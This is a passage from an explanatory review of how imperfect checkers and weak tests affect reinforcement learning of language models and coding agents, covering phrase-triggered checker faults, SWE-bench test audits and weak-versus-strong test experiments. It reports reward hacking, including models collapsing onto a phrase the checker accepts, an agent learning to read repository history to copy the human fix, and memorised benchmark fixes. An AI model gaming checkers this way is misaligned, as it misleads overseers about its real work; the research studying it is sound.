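To find out why some faults are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any output containing a particular short phrase. They measured how often the phrase appeared before training and its conditional advantage, which is how strongly an exact checker would reinforce outputs containing the phrase, on average. A positive value means that such outputs are right more often than average for the same question. Four of the runs show the pattern.

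| Phrase | Outputs containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" comes from the instructions, which the model learned to repeat endlessly without answering. "Let me verify" was associated with wrong answers about as strongly, but it was rarer. Ordinary correct answers were reinforced faster, and "Let me verify" died out. The two phrases associated with right answers became more common as those answers did, and training then plateaued.

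The worst of these checkers, "reason step by", would have looked good in advance. At the start, it accepted every right answer and about 13% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.87. The checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a J of 0.5, yet OLMo reached 87.4% with it.

J fails here because Rad and colleagues' formula gives every wrong output the same chance of passing. With a phrase-based fault, the checker accepts every wrong output that contains the phrase and rejects the rest. Training therefore replaces wrong outputs that fail with wrong outputs that pass, so F rises towards 100% and J falls towards zero. J never becomes negative, because the checker always accepts right answers, but the model can still collapse. A wrong output with the phrase gets the same reward as a right answer, so if the model produces it more readily, it can replace the right answers.

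This also explains why a checker's fault can do less harm when it occurs only some of the time. When outputs containing "python" passed only half the time, correct answers earned more reward than those outputs did, and training went almost as well as with an exact checker. When outputs containing "python" passed 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but the models did not collapse completely.

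Two further experiments suggest that the harm depends on which errors a checker makes, as well as how many. One compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models did worse with it, probably because it pushed them to overestimate or underestimate consistently. The other experiment used an instruction-tuned Qwen model (one already trained to follow requests), which never wrote the word "python", so the fault involving that word did it no harm. An error rate measured on one model's outputs may therefore be a poor guide to the risk for another model.

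Checkers in everyday use have faults of this kind. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, collected 307,420 verdicts from four programs that compare mathematical answers with a key. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were certain to be equivalent to the right one. Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures of one widely used program in its default setting, and a full stop at the end could be enough for a rejection. A student can learn to leave out a full stop, so this fault would probably only delay it.

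Another of the programs allowed a difference of 0.01% from the right answer. As a result, it rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more. Overall, it accepted off-by-one answers in 16% of the cases where it returned a verdict. Xin did not train a model with these programs. A student could exploit this fault only on questions with large answers, where it would have no reason to get the last digit right.

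A checker's verdicts do not show that a student has started to exploit a fault in the checker, as with the model in *Soft-SVeRL* that graded its own answers too leniently. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this point by pairing one record of verdicts from training with three different assumptions about which outputs are correct. Correctness rises under two of the assumptions and eventually falls under the third.

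Occasional exact checks can repair part of the damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. An exact check at one step in ten was enough to turn most of a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse took one at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the feature that triggered the fault and learned to combine it with correct work. If an exact check costs a hundred times as much as a faulty one, checking becomes about eleven times as expensive with an exact check at one step in ten, and about fifty times as expensive with one at every second step.

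### Checkers that weaken as models improve

The calculations so far assume that a checker's error rates stay fixed unless the student learns to exploit a fault. Those rates can also change as the student's work improves, because its remaining mistakes become harder to spot.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and then grade one another's solutions without an answer key. On mathematics, the grader Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the graders rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the solver was stronger, in mathematics and in two other subject areas. They accepted right solutions at a high rate, which rose only slightly for stronger solvers.

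The likely reason is that weak and strong models make different kinds of mistakes. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors visible on the surface. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well but reaches the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found that surface errors became less common as models improved.

This appears to conflict with Stroebl and colleagues, who found that false positives were more of a problem for weaker models. They measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which depends on the model's success rate as well as on the checker. Suppose a weak model succeeds 20% of the time and a strong one 60%, and a grader accepts 95% of right solutions from either. With the rejection rates above, it accepts 32% of the weak model's wrong solutions and 83% of the strong one's. Filtering raises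 the weak model's share of right solutions from 20% to 43%, and the strong model's from 60% to 63%. The strong model's accepted solutions are still more reliable, but the grader contributed very little to that.

Experiments with GPT-4o as the grader followed this pattern. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B led the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points afterwards. Filtering helped models of low to moderate ability most and the strongest models little.

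Graders often work out their own solution and compare, so they may reject a right answer when their own is wrong. This risk is greater on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report that graders in this study rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. At the edge of a student's ability, right answers are rare and the grader is more likely to reject them.

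Zhou and colleagues, though, compared different models rather than following one model through training. Gupta and Joshi's review of work published up to September 2026 gives more direct evidence for some kinds of checker. In one run, a model earned rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The accuracy of those rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. In another study, a weak model graded a student's medical answers against a checklist. Of the items for which the student newly gained credit, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger grader showed no such trend.

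For checkers that use a trusted answer key or set of tests, the review treats the decline as a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly during reinforcement learning. The effect may well be smaller with an answer key, since a persuasive argument does not change whether the final number matches. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. None of the studies trained agents on long tasks with imperfect checks, and there is still no theory for exploitable errors like the one for random errors.

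If the decline does occur within training, it would hurt most when a student is close to overtaking its teacher. Early on, the student makes many obvious mistakes, which even a mediocre grader can remove. By the time it performs as well as its teacher, its remaining mistakes are likely to be as plausible as the teacher's. In the example above, J is 0.63 for the weak model's solutions and 0.12 for the strong one's. If the checker's errors were random, a drop that large would make progress much slower. Training would also reward correctness less relative to any feature that reliably wins approval. This is a particular concern for graders of written proofs, which have to judge the argument itself. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the student's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. For a student near its teacher's level, only the later measurement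 shows whether the checker can still tell the student's right answers from its wrong ones.

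## Bug fixes that pass the tests and are still wrong

In 2026, several research groups examined AI-written bug fixes that had passed their tests to see how many were correct.

### How SWE-bench marks a fix

Most of this research uses one family of benchmarks. The original, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users of a project report bugs or request features in posts called issues. Somebody then proposes a change, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one test go from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

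For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's repository (all its code) as it stood before the human fix. On average that is 195 words of description and 438,000 lines of code. The model returns a patch, which is a list of lines to add, change or remove. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model never sees:

- Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. These check whether the patch resolves the issue.
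- Tests that passed both before and after the human fix. These check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. A typical task has about 51 tests for existing behaviour, but 60% of tasks have only one test for the fix itself.

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. The leading agent reached 78.8% on it by the end of 2025. A harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

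The tests in all three benchmarks come from the programmers who fixed the original issues. A programmer who writes a fix and a test together wants the test to confirm that fix, and has little reason to imagine the wrong fixes someone else might write. The test can therefore miss mistakes, and it can also require details that only the original fix has.

### A missing conversion in Django

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue was a request to change Django so that it passes the password in an environment variable when it starts the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database. An environment variable is a named piece of text that one program can hand to another.

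Environment variables have to be text, so the human fix converted the password to text before passing it on. A password stored as the number 12345 would become "12345" and work. Without the conversion, the number causes a Python error and the command fails. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches without the conversion passed that test, including one from the top agent on the leaderboard. They all failed once Yu and colleagues added a test with a non-text password.

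The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so one could argue that these patches did everything the user asked. But they also fail on a setting that the human fix handles. Deciding whether a patch is wrong can require judging what people meant, even when the final check is a program.

The error is also systematic, since many patches left out the same step. If developers used the original test as a reward, patches with and without the conversion would score the same, so the reward would not teach the student to include it.

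### Stronger tests

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote extra tests, removed requirements that only the human fix would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message, and then added tests for relevant lines of code that no test had run.

It then wrote wrong patches on purpose, each of which had to pass the existing tests. One task involved a file format in which the word "NO", in any mix of capital and small letters, marks missing data. The wrong patch recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", and none of the existing tests included "No". If a majority of three model judgments found that a patch was really wrong, the model wrote a new test to catch it. This step was much more productive than running more lines of code. It raised the number of tasks on which the new tests caught at least one previously accepted patch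 from 198 to 251.

The researchers then ran the stronger tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents. About one in five (2,184) failed, and the agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The drop varied a lot between agents, as these five show.

| Agent | Original tests | Stronger tests | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 |
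| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 |
| TRAE (June 2025 version) | 75.2% | 58.0% | 7 → 18 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 20 → 11 |
| Warp (June 2025 version) | 71.0% | 52.6% | 26 → 30 |

OpenHands went from 3.4 points behind the June version of TRAE to 3.2 points ahead of it, and from almost level with Warp to 8.6 points ahead.

Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed related ones. Simple slips such as off-by-one errors were rare.

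The researchers inspected the stronger tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks wrongly required details specific to the human fix. They corrected these tests by hand. Leaving the 53 tasks out of the re-marking gives a more cautious estimate of 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%, and an average fall of 11.2 points, which still means the original tests accepted many faulty patches.

SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks but not better tests. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, stronger tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average.

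### Tests that reject good fixes

Stronger tests catch wrong fixes that would otherwise pass, but SWE-bench also rejects some correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks (about 82), or 16% of the whole benchmark.

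In one of these tasks, the human fix added a function called "get_annotation". The issue never mentions that name, but the tests load the function by name, so a correct fix that calls it something else fails before the tests can start. In another, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description given to the model covers only one.

Faults like these also reward models for remembering the original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new parameter that the task description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench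 Pro instead.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks in a separate check, and based on their verdicts, 249 were broken (34.1% of all 731).

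Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Some task descriptions left out things that the tests required or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Yu and colleagues found at least one wrongly accepted patch on 65% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks they sampled. Their figure measures something different, because a single bad patch was enough for a task to be counted, whereas OpenAI counted tasks that it considered broken.

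In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked only for tests that are too strict. They asked two AI models whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged a task when both answered no. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. In one flagged task, a date form crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The test required the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", although the issue didn't specify what it should return.

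To test these flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the suspect requirements in SWE-bench Verified. Of 2,186 patches from leading agents that had failed only the tests for the fix, 61% passed the loosened tests. This is an upper limit on how many were right, because looser tests also let more wrong patches through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

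The two re-markings allow a rough estimate of how well SWE-bench Verified checks patches. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and the original tests accepted 11,041 of the 15,000 attempts and rejected 3,959. Some 2,184 of the accepted patches were wrong by the stronger tests, and up to 1,331 of the rejected ones were right by the looser tests. If the 30 agents in the two studies were similar, the original tests accept 87% to 100% of right patches and 36% to 45% of wrong ones, which gives a J between 0.42 and 0.64.

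A checker like that is good enough to learn from if its errors are random, but errors like the missing password conversion are not, so J probably overstates how much a student could learn from these tests.

### What maintainers would merge

Even a patch that passes better tests may not meet a project's standard for new contributions. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models and covered 95 tasks. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

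Maintainers can disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes to review. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The automated scores don't need this adjustment because every human fix passes the tests.

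After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 points below the automated scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human fixes, and the true acceptance rate could easily be ten points above or below 68%. A gap would remain in either case.

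METR assumed that maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, it found a valid patch for only one issue. The gap between this result and Aggarwal and Hu's 61% may partly reflect how the samples were chosen. METR did not choose its patches at random, and Aggarwal and Hu looked only at tasks where they already suspected the tests. A maintainer might also reject a patch that fixes the bug. The true rate of false negatives is probably between the two results, and nobody has measured it well.

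METR does not claim that the models in its study were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and later models may do better. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers didn't have the automatic checks they normally rely on. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier for the models to meet.

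METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes data suggesting that recent models speed developers up, while those of early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. But these data don't measure how many of the newer models' patches a maintainer would accept.

### Wrong behaviour and poor code

METR's maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs, and some broke other code. In both cases the program does something wrong, so a better test could catch it. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* caught hundreds of such patches.

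Other rejections were about code quality, for instance because a patch was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. More tests mostly wouldn't catch these problems, because they needn't affect what the program does. Suppose one patch adds a three-line function and another pastes the same three lines into ten places. The two programs may give identical results for every possible input, so no test of their behaviour can tell them apart, but the next person who changes the pasted lines will have to find all ten copies.

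Some reviewers' demands fall between the two. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed change to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The change did what it was supposed to, but a reviewer objected that it altered a public format other people's programs depended on. A test can check for this kind of problem once somebody has thought of it.

He and colleagues turned such objections into 303 tasks, each with one set of tests for the bug and another for the reviewer's requirement. Four models produced 644 patches that fixed the bug, but 221 of those (34%) violated the requirement, even though the instructions stated it. The best of the four, GPT-5.5, met the requirement in 70.5% of its working fixes. When the instructions left the requirement out, its rate fell to 54.6%, so not knowing the requirement explains only some of the violations.

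He and colleagues had to discard vague review comments and those about naming, formatting and documentation to get requirements they could test. Software can enforce some formatting rules, but a reader has to judge much of what they discarded.

One alternative is to write down what a good reader would look for. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes a benchmark for which maintainers define what makes a patch mergeable in their own project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a grader scores each patch against a weighted checklist, and a patch that fails any essential item gets zero. Cognition reports that the benchmark has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro and that each task took about 40 hours of work. That comes to 4,000 hours for the main set of 100 tasks. At the same rate, 10,000 training tasks would take 400,000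 hours, or roughly 200 people working full-time for a year.

### A higher score without better work

A student can therefore score higher than its teacher on the tests without being better at fixing bugs, for instance by learning to handle only the tested cases. Its code can also become harder to maintain without affecting the reward.

Models with similar test scores can differ in other ways. In METR's study, 61 patches by GPT-5 and 60 by Claude Opus 4 passed the tests, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality. METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. Judged by the tests, this was 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 31 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but judged by maintainers it was 2 minutes for GPT-5 and 6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These estimates are unstable, so the reversal is only suggestive, but test scores alone would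 not have revealed it.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an actual student and teacher. The student, a coding model with 30 billion parameters, learned first from its teacher's repairs that had passed the tests, and then from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. With a deliberately weak teacher, the student resolved 208 of 688 tasks on SWE-bench Pro, compared with the teacher's 192. With the stronger teacher used in the main experiment, the student scored 31.7%, still below the teacher's 38.5%.

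The student passed the tests on 16 more tasks than its weak teacher, a lead of 2.3 points, but only those tests were used to measure the lead. When Yu and colleagues re-marked 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, the agents' scores fell by between 10.6 and 18.4 points. If stronger tests lowered the student's and the teacher's scores by amounts that differed nearly as widely, the lead could grow, disappear or reverse. The student may well be better than its teacher, but this comparison can't establish that.

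No published study seems to have compared a student with its teacher under any of the stricter standards. *SWE-OPD* (2026), which trains coding agents by on-policy distillation, also compares its models by the share of tasks they resolve. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who re-marked existing patches from 29 leaderboard entries in which each model worked with only a command line. The smaller of two related models, Devstral small, led Devstral by 2.6 points on the original tests and by 0.2 points, a single task, on the stronger ones. Yu and colleagues do not identify either model as the other's teacher.

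Researchers could do half of the missing comparison with little effort by running the stronger tests, which are public, on patches that a student and teacher have already written. Comparing code quality would take maintainers' time, though METR completed its 296 reviews with four people.

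## The same model trained on weak and on strong tests

Wrong programs that pass the tests inflate a model's score, and they may also affect what it learns. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this by training one model twice on the same tasks, once with weak tests as the checker and once with strong ones.

### The experiment and its main result

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 exercises for 400 steps. A program earned its reward by passing the original tests in the weak arm and the MBPP+ tests in the strong arm. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each arm five times with different random seeds.

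Both versions of the model then wrote programs for 292 unfamiliar exercises, which Zhang marked with the larger kind of test suite. Zhang had preregistered this comparison, fixing the method and the success criterion before seeing the results. The weak tests would count as benign if they lowered the model's score by less than 1.5 points.

The model finished 0.20 points higher when trained on strong tests than when trained on weak ones, and the upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points (with 95% confidence). During training, it had received 8.37 points more reward with the weak tests. The weak tests therefore inflated the training score a lot without measurably reducing the model's skill.

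The experiment rules out a large loss in points, but the loss could still be large relative to what the training achieved. Both arms improved by only about two points overall, with gains of less than three points on unfamiliar MBPP exercises and less than two on the other exercises. A loss of 0.75 points, the upper bound, would be roughly a third of the overall gain.

### How bad the weak tests were

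About 15% of the programs rewarded in the weak arm, 2,821 in all, failed the strong tests. Zhang first counted them all as false positives, then classified each one under written rules and found that only 47.6% had real bugs. The plausible range is wide, from 36% to 61%, because many of the programs came from the same few exercises.

Most of the others failed because of problems with the strong tests or time limits. One exercise asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a piece of text. MBPP+ took its expected answers from a reference solution that had a bug, so 48 of its 102 tests could fail a correct program. For "Aaa", the expected answer was 0 instead of 1. Zhang's first estimate of the share with real bugs was 68.8%, and it fell as more faults like this were found. The checker in the strong arm was therefore flawed too, and the scoring of unfamiliar exercises had the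 same kinds of flaw.

For this model, the weak tests were a fairly good checker. About half of the weak arm's attempts failed at least one of the two sets of tests, and the weak tests accepted about 18% of those. They rejected very few programs that passed the strong tests. That gives a J of about 0.8, or 0.9 if only confirmed bugs count as wrong. The last section's rough estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 0.42 to 0.64. If the errors behaved like random ones, a J of 0.8 would slow learning only slightly, so a small gap between the arms isn't surprising.

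### An audit before training

Zhang also predicted which exercises would produce false positives. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each exercise. An exercise's leakiness was the share of programs that failed the strong tests among those that passed the weak ones. If 10 programs passed the weak tests and four of those failed the strong tests, the leakiness was 40%.

This audit needs only one round of sampling, and it worked well. Leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training (1 would mean the exercises ranked in the same order on both measures). The correlation barely changed when Zhang controlled for difficulty. On the 77 exercises the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

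Zhang repeated the experiment with two more models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. For both, the average loss from weak tests stayed within the 1.5-point limit, although on MBPP exercises alone the Llama result was too uncertain to meet it.

| Model | Correlation between audit and false positives | Extra false positives on flagged exercises | False positives with real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
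| Qwen | 0.80 | +43.8 points | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek | 0.81 | +45.6 points | 45.4% |
| Llama | 0.70 | +34.4 points | 62.8% |

The Llama figure for real bugs is the least certain, because Zhang audited those programs less thoroughly.

Repairing the tests for the 18 worst exercises would remove about half of the Qwen model's false positives, though some of those repairs would be to the strong tests. The main limitation is that the audit needs strong tests to compare against, and a developer who had them for every task could simply train on them. The audit would be more useful where good tests are expensive, if a developer could write them for a sample of tasks and estimate how often the collection's existing tests accept wrong solutions.

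The audit was much worse at predicting damage. On the 47 unfamiliar MBPP exercises with some leakiness, the Qwen model trained on strong tests finished 1.6 points ahead of the one trained on weak tests. But five exercises accounted for 60% of that gap, and with the DeepSeek model, the version trained on weak tests was ahead by 1.4 points.

### Old mistakes or new tricks

Rewarding wrong programs could teach a model to exploit the tests, by finding a shortcut that passes and using it more and more. Or it could merely keep rewarding mistakes the model already makes, without correcting them. Zhang calls this selection. If the model is learning to exploit the tests, false positives should become more common during training.

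The share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, although false positives could have spread. In 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so training on those groups reinforced only programs that the strong tests reject.

The wrong programs also didn't look like a trick learned in training. On the exercise with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different from one another. Zhang then sampled new programs from the three untrained models on 11 such exercises and kept those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. On nine of the 11 exercises (seven or ten by other ways of counting), the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training.

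Zhang had not preregistered these last two analyses, but did preregister a longer run of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models. Groups in which only false positives passed did not become more common during that run. The evidence for this is good for DeepSeek but weaker for Llama, where the analysis would have missed a four-point rise over the whole run about 63% of the time.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut that did spread. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in repositories that still contained the project's later history, including the human fix. At step 10, about 5% of attempts ran a command to look into this history. By step 200, 99% did, and the mean reward was 0.30 higher as a result. They now delete the history before training.

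This shortcut also started as something the model did occasionally, so the line between the two possibilities isn't sharp. It probably matters more that the same command works on every task. Rewarding it on one task makes it more likely on all the others, as with the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments described earlier. Forgetting an edge case in one MBPP exercise helps only with that exercise. Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction and put the MBPP result among errors that a model cannot trigger at will.

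### Longer tasks

Two experiments from autumn 2026 compared weak and strong tests on bug fixes in real repositories. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran one, reported in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, and Liu and colleagues ran the other.

| | Zhang | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion |
| Training tasks | 250 short exercises | 4,889 bug fixes | 512 bug fixes |
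| Tasks given stronger tests | All | All | 143 |
| Runs per arm | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Gain on unfamiliar tasks | 0.2 points | At least 3.6 points | −0.1 and +1.1 points on two benchmarks |

Liu and colleagues used only tasks where they had found that a plausible wrong patch could pass the tests. One test for the image library Pillow called a function that should invert black-and-white images but did not check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. After a model had strengthened the tests, training on the strong tests produced a model that resolved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at step 200, while the one trained on the weak tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. The model trained on the strong tests did better on these new tasks even though it earned full marks on fewer training tasks.

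Zhang and colleagues found no detectable gain. Their new tests covered just over a quarter of the training tasks and caught only about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing patches, so the two arms had fairly similar checkers. This may be why Liu and colleagues got a different result. Chance could also have contributed, since Liu and colleagues ran each arm once, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment SWE-bench Verified scores typically varied by one or two points between runs of the same arm.

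Zhang and colleagues' experiment also gives some support to the idea of selection on longer tasks. They marked the weak arm's patches again with the new tests, which rejected about 19% of its passing patches on the affected tasks. This rate held throughout training, so the weak arm did not learn to make more of these mistakes. The strong arm hardly learned to avoid them, even though it had trained on the new tests. It passed those tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the weak arm in the two runs they compared.

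Tests that reject good fixes did more visible harm. When Zhang and colleagues removed or repaired the tasks with these tests, the model's scores rose by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Training on such tasks rewards a model for guessing details missing from the issue, such as the exact wording of a warning.

Neither experiment directly measured whether strong tests lead to fewer bugs. Both scored unfamiliar tasks with the benchmarks' own tests, which accept many wrong patches.

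More tests may not be enough when the task is very hard. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents richer tests to work against on long programming tasks, and measured the gap between their scores on those tests and on hidden ones. The results were mixed, and on a task to write a C compiler the gap grew by 25 points because the agent struggled to meet many conflicting demands at once.

### Stronger models

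A larger model can also benefit from better tests on short problems. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that two ways of improving the training tests each added about 1.5% to a 32-billion-parameter model's results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

A side experiment by Zhang suggests that the original MBPP tests would be much worse at catching a stronger model's errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far more capable model than those in the training experiment, wrote 1,512 programs for MBPP exercises. Of these, 1,442 passed the original tests, including 217 that failed the strong tests. Among the 287 programs that failed at least one set of tests, 76% passed the original tests, compared with about 18% for the small model. Even if only half of the 217 had real bugs, the share would be around 60%. The gap in the main experiment may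 therefore not stay small for a strong model, even on the same exercises.

Asking a strong model to read the programs may not solve this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the correct program above the false positive in 89% of pairs written by the small model, but in only 62% of pairs it had written itself. A second strong model did no better on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs, so the gap is probably not due to DeepSeek-V4-Pro favouring its own work.

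### What a test near the frontier would need

None of these experiments included a teacher for the student to surpass. If weak tests mostly leave existing mistakes in place, a student distilled from a teacher would tend to keep the teacher's mistakes in behaviour the tests don't cover. It could then surpass the teacher on tested behaviour and match it on the rest.

Distillation can also pass on a habit that reinforcement learning then amplifies. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models not trained on these examples also learned to cheat, but their true performance levelled off. Filtering the examples by true correctness removed the inherited cheating.

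A more informative experiment would train a student distilled from a stronger teacher on long repository tasks, using weak tests in one arm and strong tests in the other. The researchers would then score both arms and the teacher by a standard that neither arm had trained on, such as new tests backed by maintainers' reviews of a sample. They would also need to measure false positives in the student's work before, during and after training, to distinguish mistakes it already made from tricks it learned during training.

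The comparison would have to be precise, because a student's lead can be as small as the 2.3 points in *SWE-growth*. Even with five runs per arm on short exercises, Zhang could not reliably detect gaps much smaller than 1.5 points. If scores on repository tasks have a standard deviation of two points between runs, each arm would need 32 runs to reduce the standard error of the difference between the arms to half a point. Fewer runs would be enough if matching their seeds removed some of the noise.

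## A coding agent that matched its teacher without tests

Training on tests requires a repository with good tests and a working setup to run them, and a lot of private code has neither. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train coding agents without tests. The work comes mainly from a team of five at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. They wanted a method that was simpler than reinforcement learning and that let companies train an agent on their own code without sending that code to anyone else.

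### A second attempt in place of tests

The teacher produces each training example by doing the same job twice:

1. It receives a randomly chosen function from a repository and a vague complaint about it, drawn from a list of 51 types of bug. The function may have no such bug. The teacher explores the code and makes some change that fits the complaint, which is often a tidy-up rather than a repair.
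2. It writes a description of its change, in the style of a real request on GitHub.
3. It starts again from the original code and tries to reproduce the change, with only the description to go on.
4. A program compares the two patches line by line.

The comparison gives an overlap, r:

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

Here P₁ is the set of line changes in the first patch and P₂ is the set in the second. Suppose the first patch changes four lines, and the second makes three of those changes plus two others. The overlap is 3/4, or 0.75. The two extra changes don't affect the result, because the formula divides by the size of the first patch alone.

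Shen and colleagues call this soft verification. It measures whether the teacher can reproduce its first patch, not whether that patch is correct. If the second patch repeats the first, mistakes included, r is 1, but r can be 0 if the second patch does the same job with different code. The researchers accept this because they think examples are valuable mainly for the skills they demonstrate, such as finding the relevant code and turning a request into an edit.

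The student then learns to imitate the records of the teacher's attempts, including its reasoning, commands and edits. There is no reinforcement learning.

### Stricter checking made little difference

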